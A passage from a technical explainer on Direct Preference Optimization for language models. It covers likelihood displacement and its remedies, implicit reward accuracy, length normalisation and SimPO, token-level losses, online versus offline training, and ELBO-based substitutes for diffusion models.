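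DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The drop can't be a trade-off with helpfulness, because refusing was the only goal of the training. Lowering the probability of one refusal lowered the probability of refusals in general, much as training against "Never" had made "No" less likely. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals also lowered the refusal rate.

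### Remedies and their costs

Filtering the training data removes the pairs that cause the problem without changing the loss. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. This meant discarding the other 95% of the data, and when they kept more than 15%, refusal rates fell again.

In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the discarded pairs still contain useful information. Their simpler filter removes pairs whose two answers are about equally likely under the reference policy. On AlpacaEval 2, filtering changed DPO's length-corrected win rate only from 24.1% to 23.9%. Their method, ComPO, then makes small random changes to the model's output layer and combines those that make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected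 one less likely. Applying ComPO to the removed pairs raised the win rate to 27.1%, but the method requires testing thousands of random changes.

Another common remedy adds a supervised term, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, to the loss. This term keeps pushing the preferred answer's probability up even after the pair's weight in the DPO gradient has shrunk. The developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron used such a term. In the refusal experiment it prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. It also trains the model to imitate the recorded answers again, including their flaws, and $\lambda$ is one more setting to tune.

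A model can lose other abilities even when preferred answers stay likely. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, used a length-normalised DPO loss and a supervised term to train Qwen3.5-4B on questions about financial filings. The preferred answers stayed near their starting probability, and more than 96% of the margin came from making rejected answers less likely. Over eight runs, accuracy hardly changed on extracting facts, fell by 3.5 points on writing tool calls, and fell by 30 points on sorting requests into five categories. Most training pairs favoured answers of about 200 words, while the sorting task requires a bare label, so the model may simply have learned the wrong style. Yuan ran no comparison without the supervised term, so the experiment can't establish what caused the drop in accuracy.

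Another group of methods weakens the push against the rejected answer. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1. They proved that after one training step, the preferred answer's log-probability differs from its value under DPO by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\,g_w \cdot g_l$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers' log-probabilities. It is higher than under DPO whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is positive, as it was for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs with Llama-3-8B, including some pairs of nearly identical answers. The drawback is a smaller margin between the two answers, so they recommend an $f$ close to 1.

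However, the method has little effect when $f$ is close to 1. For a single pair, the preferred answer's probability still falls whenever $f\, g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. At $f = 0.95$, the method reverses the fall only when the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds DPO's threshold of $\|g_w\|^2$ by about 5% or less.

Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, makes the factor depend on the rejected answer's current probability. The factor stays near 1 while the rejected answer's typical token probability is well above 0.10, and drops towards 0 below 0.10, where the squeezing effect is strongest. They compared Gate-DPO on Pythia-410M with other losses, including Cal-DPO, which pulls implicit rewards towards fixed targets.

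| Method | Change in preferred log-probability | Change in log-probability gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | 14.5 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | 14.8 |
| IPO | −1.0 | 8.5 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | 7.8 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.2 | 8.5 |

The methods that protected the preferred answer's likelihood all ended with a much smaller gap between the two answers. The DPO-Shift and Gate-DPO losses also no longer follow from the RLHF objective, because they weight the two implicit rewards differently and the partition function cancels only when the weights are equal.

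### Losses from other divergences

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, keep the derivation from RLHF but change the penalty. They replace the KL divergence with the average of some function $f(t)$ over the reference policy's answers, where $t = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. (This $f$ is unrelated to the factor in DPO-Shift.) The same rearrangement as in DPO then gives each answer a score of $\beta f'(t)$, where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$. For the KL divergence, $f(t) = t\log t$, and the score is $\beta$ times the log-ratio plus a constant that cancels.

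Earlier work required $f$ to be convex. Pipano and colleagues proved that, for well-behaved functions, it is enough for $f'(t)$ to go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. This condition keeps every answer's probability above zero.

They also found that the DPO loss, which contains only the answers in the dataset, follows equally from the RLHF objective and from one that applies the penalty to those answers alone. Under this narrower objective, if some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the optimal policy moves probability to it until every answer in the dataset has a $t$ no higher than the point where $f$ is lowest. For the KL divergence that point is $1/e$, so even preferred answers end up with at most 37% of their reference probability. For χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty, the limit is about 57%. Avoiding this forced displacement requires an $f$ that is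 lowest at $t = 1$ or above.

SquaredPO uses $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, where $t$ is an answer's probability divided by its reference probability. This function is lowest at $t = 1$ and isn't convex. The loss scores an answer by $\beta (\log t)/t$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the preferred answer stays at its reference probability. To reach a margin of 0.8, the rejected answer must fall to about 1/3,000 of its reference probability under DPO, but only to about a fifth under SquaredPO. Training with SquaredPO therefore stops lowering the rejected answer's probability much sooner. But the score peaks when $t$ is about 2.7, so raising a preferred answer's probability beyond that point doesn't reduce the loss.

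Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare the results with the original model's summaries.

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO prevents the damage from long training, but no method improved much on the original model. Preferred answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, though less than under DPO. Of the preferred answers that lost probability during the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The condition on $f$ is necessary to rule out displacement, but the researchers haven't proved that it is sufficient.

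### When the fall is harmless

Even an optimal RLHF policy can make preferred answers less likely. In the earlier example with three answers, people prefer A to C, yet the optimal policy lowers the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.36 because B is better than both. A preference pair shows only that one answer is better than another. Most open-ended requests have many good answers, and the model doesn't need to reproduce the one in the dataset.

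Benchmark results support this view. Razin and colleagues themselves note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, so displacement is probably benign in many such cases. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that plain DPO improved three recent small models on both chat benchmarks they used. On Arena-Hard, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 16.2% to 29.3% and Gemma-3-4B from 54.8% to 56.9%.

Methods meant to stop the preferred answer from becoming less likely don't reliably improve results. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on school mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and five runs per method. The variants included IPO, Cal-DPO and DPOP, which penalises the model when a preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. None was significantly better than DPO after correction for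 the number of comparisons. But the test could easily have missed gains of a few points, since even a variant that scored 4.1 points higher than DPO didn't reach significance.

Harm is more likely when few alternatives to the preferred answer are acceptable. A model that moves away from one good summary will probably write another, but a model that moves away from refusing a harmful request may comply with it. Image descriptions may also be risky, because correct and incorrect descriptions share many correct words. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train the 14-billion-parameter version of InternVL3, a 2025 model that reads images and text. Its score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image, fell from 88.5 to 86.9. They attribute the drop to displacement, but the preferred answers were still more likely at the end of training than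 under the reference policy. Their implicit reward had fallen from an earlier peak to about +2. The researchers' own loss, which weakens the push on rejected answers, kept this reward near +10 and raised the POPE score to 89.2.

Shi, Land and colleagues looked for signs that a fall in the preferred answer's probability is becoming harmful in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and used a reward model to compare their answers with those of other chatbots. The models that gave preferred answers the highest probability were not the best. Models that gave them a slightly lower probability tended to produce more varied output and perform better on new prompts, while those that gave them a higher probability tended to recall facts better.

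Shi and colleagues identify two warning signs in the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens. As preferred answers become less likely, these probabilities initially become more even. The first warning sign is that they start to concentrate again, which means that tokens outside the preferred answers are becoming dominant. The second is a fall in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes the output more random and can lead the model to switch languages in the middle of an answer. Developers can track both signs during training, which helps because the DPO loss and the margin can keep improving while the answers get worse.

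## How well does the ratio measure quality?

A model trained with DPO can also rank answers. To compare two new answers to a prompt, one computes beta times the log-ratio for each and picks the answer with the higher value. The accuracy of this procedure is the share of unseen preference pairs it ranks correctly, and guessing would give 50%. An explicit reward model can be tested in the same way.

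### Two reward models from one network

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared explicit and implicit reward models that differed as little as possible. They trained both from the same language model, on the same pairs, with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The explicit model uses one linear layer to turn the hidden embedding at the end of an answer into a score. They repeated the comparison with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each.

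The training data were 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The tests included held-out pairs, the same pairs after GPT-4.1 had reworded or translated the answers, and mathematics and code pairs from the RewardBench and RewardMATH datasets.

| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, reworded | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
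| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit reward was more accurate on chat, while the implicit reward was more accurate on code and on one of the two mathematics sets. Each test set had only 200 pairs, so the small gap in French may be due to chance. The gaps of more than ten points on the original and reworded answers are more convincing, because the explicit model was more accurate in all 18 comparisons on both sets.

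After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, both rewards ranked about 97% of held-out RewardMATH pairs correctly, but on RewardBench mathematics the explicit reward scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%. The implicit reward had scored much higher on that test after training on chat.

These runs probably overstate the problem for ordinary DPO. The researchers made five passes over a small dataset, until the models ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. Training this way gives a model more opportunity to memorise particular wordings than a short run on a large dataset would.

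### Why the wording matters

Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to how each reward responds to individual tokens. Suppose every answer is a single token, the hidden embeddings are fixed, and training changes only the last layer. For the implicit reward, that layer contains one vector per token in the vocabulary. Training on "yes" over "no" changes the vectors for those two tokens and leaves the others unchanged. The difference in log-probability between "certainly" and "nope" therefore never changes, so their implicit rewards remain equal and accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%.

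The last layer of the explicit reward model applies a single vector to the embedding of the prompt and answer together. If "yes" and "certainly" lead to similar embeddings, raising the score of one also raises the score of the other.

The implicit reward can be less accurate than guessing when answers are longer. Raising the probability of "yes" tends to lower the probability of "certainly", because both tokens are plausible in the same places. An answer that means the same as a preferred answer can therefore lose reward because it uses different words.

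One experiment tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred answers expressed agreement in four fixed wordings, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected answers expressed disagreement in four others. After training, both rewards ranked these wordings perfectly, even for new statements. When the wordings were replaced with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly, so it almost always favoured disagreement. This is an extreme case because the training data contained only eight wordings, but it shows the mechanism clearly.

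### Explanations that the experiments ruled out

Some researchers had blamed the gap on the implicit model having to produce good answers as well as recognise them, which is often harder than the recognition alone that an explicit reward model has to do. Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward can rank answers perfectly without the policy learning to produce the correct ones. To score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one, the policy need not raise the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, the factor is about 2.7. A policy that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of answering correctly could still have less than a three-in-a-billion chance when its implicit reward ranks every pair correctly.

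The researchers confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. They trained both reward models from Pythia-1B on 1,000 examples. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, and the explicit reward ranked 98.0% correctly. The implicit model produced no correct routes when prompted to write them.

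Two other differences between the models didn't explain the gap. An explicit reward model kept its advantage on chat when it averaged the embeddings of all the answer's tokens instead of using only the last token's. Removing the reference policy from the implicit reward didn't close the gap either. The researchers ran these two checks on only one language model. Their theory also doesn't explain why the implicit reward did better on code.

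They suggest that reliance on wording may be another reason DPO often trails RLHF. That is plausible, but they measured only how well the rewards rank answers and did not train policies with RLHF for comparison.

### Longer answers have larger log-ratios

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is too:

$$\hat{r}_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

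where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Suppose training makes every token of two answers 2% more likely. The log-ratio of a 100-token answer rises by about 2 and that of a 500-token answer by about 10. With a beta of 0.1, their implicit rewards are 0.2 and 1.0, although the change per token is the same. If every token becomes slightly less likely, the longer answer gets the lower score. When the preferred answer is much longer than the rejected one, the policy can therefore achieve a large margin by making all of its tokens a little more likely, including the padding.

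A simple correction is to divide each log-ratio by the length of the answer. The partition function then no longer cancels, because $\beta \log Z(x)/|y|$ differs between two answers of different lengths.

Length also reappears in the optimal policy. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward $r$, the length-normalised loss is lowest when

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{|y|\,\big(r(x,y) + c(x)\big)}{\beta},$$

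where $c(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the RLHF optimum for a different reward, one that multiplies quality by length. If two answers are equally good and $r + c$ is positive, the log-ratio of an answer twice as long is twice as large. Under standard DPO, the two log-ratios would be equal.

### SimPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, average over tokens and also drop the reference policy. Their loss for a pair is

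$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is a target margin. With a beta of 2 and a $\gamma$ of 1, the preferred answer's average log-probability per token must be 0.5 higher than the rejected answer's before the loss falls below $\log 2$. Its typical token is then about 1.65 times as likely.

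Meng and colleagues dropped the reference policy to save memory and computation, and also because DPO's score doesn't match how a model generates text. DPO scores an answer by how much its probability has changed relative to the reference policy, while the model generates text according to its own probabilities alone. They found that after DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

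Without a reference policy, a method needs to average log-probabilities over each answer's tokens. DPO's log-ratios all start at zero, but the total log-probability of a 200-token answer usually starts far below that of a 100-token one. If people preferred the longer answer, training would have to inflate its probability to make up the difference. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, the model wrote longer and worse text.

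SimPO keeps less of the derivation than length normalisation does. It has no KL penalty, so beta no longer controls the distance from a reference policy. Meng and colleagues report that the policy still stayed close to its starting point in their runs, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of language models, but this isn't guaranteed in other runs. The target margin also departs from the Bradley-Terry model. With a $\gamma$ of 1, two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 27% chance of winning, so the two chances add up to 54% instead of 100%.

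SimPO nevertheless did well on chat benchmarks. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 15.1% | 21.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 26.8% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% |

SimPO's answers were no longer than DPO's in the Llama comparison. R-DPO, which keeps the log-ratio and adds a correction for length, reached 17.4% and 27.3% on the two Mistral models. A length correction alone therefore doesn't seem to account for most of SimPO's gain. On MT-Bench, another chat test, SimPO and DPO scored almost the same.

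SimPO's advantage over DPO doesn't hold for every task. In Li's mathematics tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SimPO was the only variant that differed significantly from DPO, and it did worse. But with a 7-billion-parameter model, it had the highest accuracy of the offline methods.

### Scoring one token at a time

People label whole answers, but a model chooses one token at a time. A good answer may contain a bad sentence, and DPO trains the model to produce that sentence as strongly as the rest. Earlier token-level methods, such as TDPO and TIS-DPO, still assume that preferences between whole answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, and differ mainly in how they distribute the training signal over tokens.

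*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) applies the Bradley-Terry model to individual tokens. Its method, token-level Bregman preference optimisation (TBPO), compares the token at position $t$ in the preferred answer with the token at the same position in the rejected answer. Each token's score is the expected total reward if the model writes that token and the reference policy then finishes the answer.

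The difficulty is that the two tokens follow different text. Each prefix, meaning the prompt plus the answer so far, has its own partition function, so the two no longer cancel. With $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the two prefixes, the margin at position $t$ is

$$\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid s_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid s_w)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid s_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid s_l)}\right] + \beta\left[\log Z(s_w) - \log Z(s_l)\right].$$

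The second bracket corrects for the quality of the text so far. If the preferred answer is already well ahead, its next token should get less credit. One version of TBPO trains a small extra network to estimate $\log Z$ for each prefix. The other scores a token by how much better it is than the reference policy's average choice. This replaces the partition functions with KL divergences, which are easier to estimate.

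Training then matches the margin to the odds that one token beats the other. Kim and colleagues had already described DPO as this kind of ratio matching for whole answers and proposed BPO, a family of losses with the same optimum. TBPO applies BPO at each token position and averages the results, so its loss doesn't grow with the length of the answer.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that TBPO recovers the best policy at every prefix if the network is flexible enough and their preference model holds. That model is a strong assumption, because it treats the label for a whole answer as a series of comparisons between tokens at the same position, even if one answer is concluding while the other is still on its introduction. It also multiplies the chances at each position to get the chance that the whole answer wins. With two positions and a 70% chance at each, the preferred answer wins with probability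 0.49 and loses with probability 0.09, which sum to 0.58 instead of 1. TBPO's loss also ignores every token beyond the end of the shorter answer.

The results are better than those objections might suggest. Nguyen and colleagues trained two models and averaged their scores over six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.3 | 66.2 |
| BPO | 58.3 | 65.7 |
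| TDPO | 58.4 | 67.9 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.7 | 66.8 |
| TBPO, with estimated partition functions | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| TBPO, with KL divergences | 60.7 | 70.5 |

BPO, which applies the same family of losses as TBPO to whole answers, did slightly worse than DPO, so TBPO's gain probably comes from working at the token level. On 200 Anthropic dialogues, TBPO also had the highest length-corrected win rates and the shortest answers. These tests measure the trained policies, so they don't show whether a token-level reward would rank reworded answers any better.

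### A better loss or fresher answers?

RLHF and the original form of DPO differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Lanchantin and colleagues, whose chat results with DPO and GRPO appeared earlier, designed their experiments to separate the effect of the loss from that of the sampling.

All the runs, including the offline ones, had an explicit reward, which came from a reward model for the chat answers and from a program that checked the mathematical ones. In offline DPO, the starting Llama model wrote all the answers, while in online DPO the current policy wrote them at every step. Semi-online DPO updated the model that wrote the answers only once every few steps.

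| Training | Math500 accuracy | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Moving from offline to online DPO added 5 points on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and between 12 and 23 points on Arena-Hard. Switching from online DPO to GRPO made little difference on Math500, and combining the two losses made no substantial difference to the mathematics runs either. On chat, the two judges ranked online DPO and GRPO differently. As on AlpacaEval, using fresh answers mattered far more than the choice between these two losses. Some of the gain may have come from updating the reference policy, which the researchers also did in some runs and which lets the model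 move further from where it started.

A theorem in Kim and colleagues' study of sampling quality helps explain the result. If the probability of each answer can change independently, a DPO step makes an answer more likely when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance predicted by the implicit reward. The change grows with the size of this error. The probability of an answer that never appears in the data doesn't change. Training on samples from the current policy therefore corrects errors on the answers the model now writes, including wordings missing from the original dataset.

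Fresh sampling also seems to limit likelihood displacement. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, preferred answers did not become much less likely, and adding a supervised term to keep them likely did not help.

Online training also has problems. The reward model scored long answers higher, so chat answers grew longer during training. In the mathematics runs, answers could suddenly become very short if the reference policy stayed fixed, and accuracy then fell. DPO training also tended to diverge suddenly, a problem the researchers reduced by changing an optimiser setting. Training with an explicit reward did not preserve skills outside the trained task either, since online DPO on chat alone cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%.

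Fresh answers help more when the model is already more capable. In Li's mathematics experiments, a version of GRPO scored slightly below the best offline methods on a 0.5-billion-parameter model while using 46 times the compute. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it scored 58.0%, compared with 49.8% for DPO and 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning. Li attributes this to the larger model finding enough correct solutions to learn from its own answers.

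The number of quality evaluations matters too. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO in protein structure prediction, giving both the same number of evaluations. The two performed about equally with 100 evaluations. With 1,000, online DPO reached an average structural similarity score of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. The test used a single protein, so it is only indirect evidence about language models.

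### Where developers use DPO now

DPO is still a common stage in training autoregressive models, often after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes these three methods as the main parts of a modern post-training recipe.

Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, has a DPO stage that accepts sequences of up to 8,192 tokens. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused its settings but cut the maximum to 2,048 tokens. This kept 87% of the responses complete and made training nine times faster. Each run then took five hours on six GPUs, an amount of compute available to many academic groups.

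*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the open model of the same name, treats offline and online DPO as methods to combine. It describes tests of learning rates, batch sizes and beta values for offline, length-normalised and online DPO, and of several ways to use offline and online training together.

*Thomson* (2026), another developers' report, gives the clearest reason for keeping an offline stage. The developers found existing preference data cheaper than reinforcement learning for teaching behaviours they could specify in advance, such as the model's identity and output format. They skipped a separate supervised stage and ran DPO twice, first on a broad mixture of preferences and then on synthetic examples of agentic research tasks. They then applied reinforcement learning to the resulting model.

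## Why can some models not compute the ratio?

The language models described so far all write one token after another, which makes the log-ratio easy to compute. Diffusion models, which produce images and increasingly text, do not generate outputs this way. They also assign every output a probability, but calculating it exactly would take far too much computation. Applying DPO to them therefore requires a substitute for the log-ratio, and the usual one can be too high or too low.

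### Scoring a finished answer

DPO requires four log-probabilities for each preference pair. The two from the policy in training must be differentiable, because their gradients determine how the parameters change. Generating 100 tokens with an autoregressive model takes 100 passes through the network, but scoring a finished answer takes only one. All the tokens already exist, so the network can process them in parallel, and its design stops each position from using later tokens. The software then adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens to get the log-probability of the whole answer.

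The result is exact because the model normalises its probabilities one token at a time. GPT-2, for example, sums over 50,257 scores at each position instead of over all possible answers. If the next-token probabilities add up to one after every possible beginning, the probabilities of whole answers do too. Every operation is differentiable, so backpropagation gives the gradient for all the parameters at once.

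### When is a likelihood tractable?

The likelihood of an output is the probability that the model assigns to it or, for continuous outputs such as images, the probability density. For DPO, a likelihood is tractable if it is exact, quick enough to compute at every training step, and differentiable with respect to the model's parameters. The likelihoods of autoregressive models meet all three conditions. Estimating the likelihood by generating many answers and counting how often a given one appears would meet none of them. An answer with a log-probability of −69 appears about once in $10^{30}$ samples, and a count has no gradient.

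Normalising flows also have tractable likelihoods. A normalising flow turns random noise $z$ into an output $y$ through an invertible function, so each output comes from exactly one noise value. The density of the output is the density of that noise, corrected for how much the function stretches the space around it:

$$\log p(y) = \log p_0(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial y}\right|.$$

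If the function doubles a single number, an output of 1 comes from a noise value of 0.5. The standard normal density at 0.5 is about 0.35, and the stretching halves it to about 0.18. The determinant that measures this stretching takes a lot of computation for an arbitrary network with many outputs, so designers choose architectures that make it easy to compute. Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative models, lists exact likelihoods among the strengths of flow-based models.

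Flow-matching models don't have those restrictions. Their network predicts a velocity that gradually moves noise towards an output. An exact likelihood exists, but computing it requires tracking how the flow expands and contracts along the whole path. In *Flow Matching Policy Gradients*, McAllister, Ge and colleagues (2025) call this computationally prohibitive, so the ratio is impractical to compute for these models.

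A different sampling procedure can sometimes make the likelihood computable. *GenPO++* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow model for robot control that computes each state from the previous two. This procedure can be reversed exactly, and its determinant depends only on fixed constants. It gives the exact joint likelihood of an action and the state just before it. A preference dataset contains only the final outputs, so this method wouldn't directly give DPO the ratio it needs.

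Diffusion models learn to reverse a process that gradually corrupts data, which for text usually means masking tokens. A masked diffusion language model starts from a fully masked answer and fills in the tokens over several steps. The same answer can arise in many ways, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. If the model fills in one token at a time, a 100-token answer has about $9 \times 10^{157}$ possible orders. Even if the orders share computation, the network still has to process about $10^{30}$ partly masked versions of the answer. For a model that reasons before answering, the probability of an answer is a sum over every reasoning text that could have come before it.

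An intractable likelihood is different from one that a provider withholds. Suppose a company offers an autoregressive model through an online service that returns only text. The model computes next-token probabilities whenever it generates text, so the company can run DPO on it, but its customers cannot. If the service returned log-probabilities, customers could use the model as a frozen reference policy, but they would still need its weights to train it. With a diffusion model, by contrast, having the weights does not make the likelihood easier to compute.

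### The evidence lower bound

Let $z$ stand for the hidden steps that lead to an answer, such as the order in which a masked model fills in the tokens. Then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(y, z \mid x).$$

Each term is easy to compute, but there are too many of them. Running the model and averaging over the hidden steps it happens to take doesn't help, because few of those steps lead to the answer in question. The solution is to work backwards from the answer with a distribution $q(z \mid x, y)$ that proposes only hidden steps compatible with it. For a masked model, one can take the finished answer and mask its tokens in a random order. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q$ turns the sum into an average:

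$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(y,z \mid x)}{q(z \mid x,y)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y,z \mid x)}{q(z \mid x,y)}\right] = \mathrm{ELBO}(y).$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Moving the logarithm inside the average turns the many steps of a diffusion model into a sum of separate terms, and a few random samples give an unbiased estimate of that sum. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach from variational autoencoders, a type of generative model from 2013, to the diffusion models of 2015 and 2020.

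Suppose a masked model fills in a two-word answer in either order with equal probability. The probabilities of the two words multiply to 0.3 if it starts with the left word and to 0.1 if it starts with the right. The answer's probability is the average, 0.2, and its logarithm is −1.61. The ELBO instead averages the logarithms of 0.3 and 0.1, which gives −1.75.

The difference between the true log-likelihood and the ELBO is the bound gap, here 0.14. Splitting $\pi(y,z \mid x)$ into $\pi(y \mid x)\,\pi(z \mid x,y)$ shows what it consists of:

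$$\mathrm{ELBO}(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - D(y), \qquad D(y) = \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x,y)\,\|\,\pi(z \mid x,y)\big).$$

The gap measures how far the proposed hidden steps differ from the steps the model actually takes to reach the answer. In the example, $q$ gives each order a probability of 0.5, but when the model produces this answer, it starts with the left word 75% of the time. The KL divergence between these two distributions is 0.14.

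Some models with hidden steps train $q$ to make the gap smaller. Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *DiPOD* that $q$ is the fixed corruption process in a diffusion model, so only a change in the model itself can close the gap. A perfectly trained masked model would have no gap, because under the true distribution of text the product is the same whichever word comes first. Real networks are not fully consistent in this way.

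### Subtracting one bound from another

The obvious way to adapt DPO is to replace each of its four log-probabilities with an ELBO. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same substitution to KTO, a relative of DPO that doesn't need paired answers.

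Subtracting the reference policy's ELBO from the policy's gives

$$\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(y) - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \big(D_\theta(y) - D_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big).$$

Each ELBO is a lower bound, but the difference between two ELBOs is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the log-ratio. Suppose an answer has a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −41 under the reference policy, so the true log-ratio is 1. If the ELBO is 3 below the log-probability for the policy and 5 below it for the reference policy, the ELBOs are −43 and −46, and the apparent log-ratio is 3. If these gaps are swapped, the apparent log-ratio is −1, which has the wrong sign. Hu and colleagues prove the same result for the ratio itself, where the apparent ratio is the true one multiplied by $e^{D_{\mathrm{ref}} - D_\theta}$, and $D_\theta$ and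 $D_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the gaps for the policy and the reference policy. In the first case, the apparent ratio is about 20, while the true ratio is about 2.7.

*Generative Frontiers* (2026) warns against comparing the ELBOs of models with different kinds of hidden steps, because the gap between each model's ELBO and its true log-likelihood is generally intractable and may differ between models. Comparing a policy with its reference policy is safer because both have the same kind of hidden steps. They also start as the same model, so their gaps are equal at first and the apparent log-ratio is correctly zero. Any later error comes from changes in the policy's gap during training.

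Zhu and colleagues describe the ELBO's bias as negligible for a well-trained model and argue that the symmetric form of the DPO loss reduces what remains. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *GDSD*, calling the gap non-negligible and a source of error in likelihood ratios. Nobody can settle the disagreement by computing the exact gap for a full-size model, because that would require the intractable likelihood.

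The argument from symmetry holds only if training changes the gaps of the preferred and rejected answers by the same amount, so that the changes cancel in the margin. But the loss falls when the preferred answer's ELBO rises and the rejected answer's falls, so training can lower it by shrinking the preferred answer's gap and widening the rejected answer's. If the preferred answer's gap shrinks by 1 and the rejected answer's grows by 2, the difference between the apparent log-ratios rises by 3 without any change in either probability. With a beta of 0.1, that adds 0.3 to the margin.

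### The case for ignoring the gap

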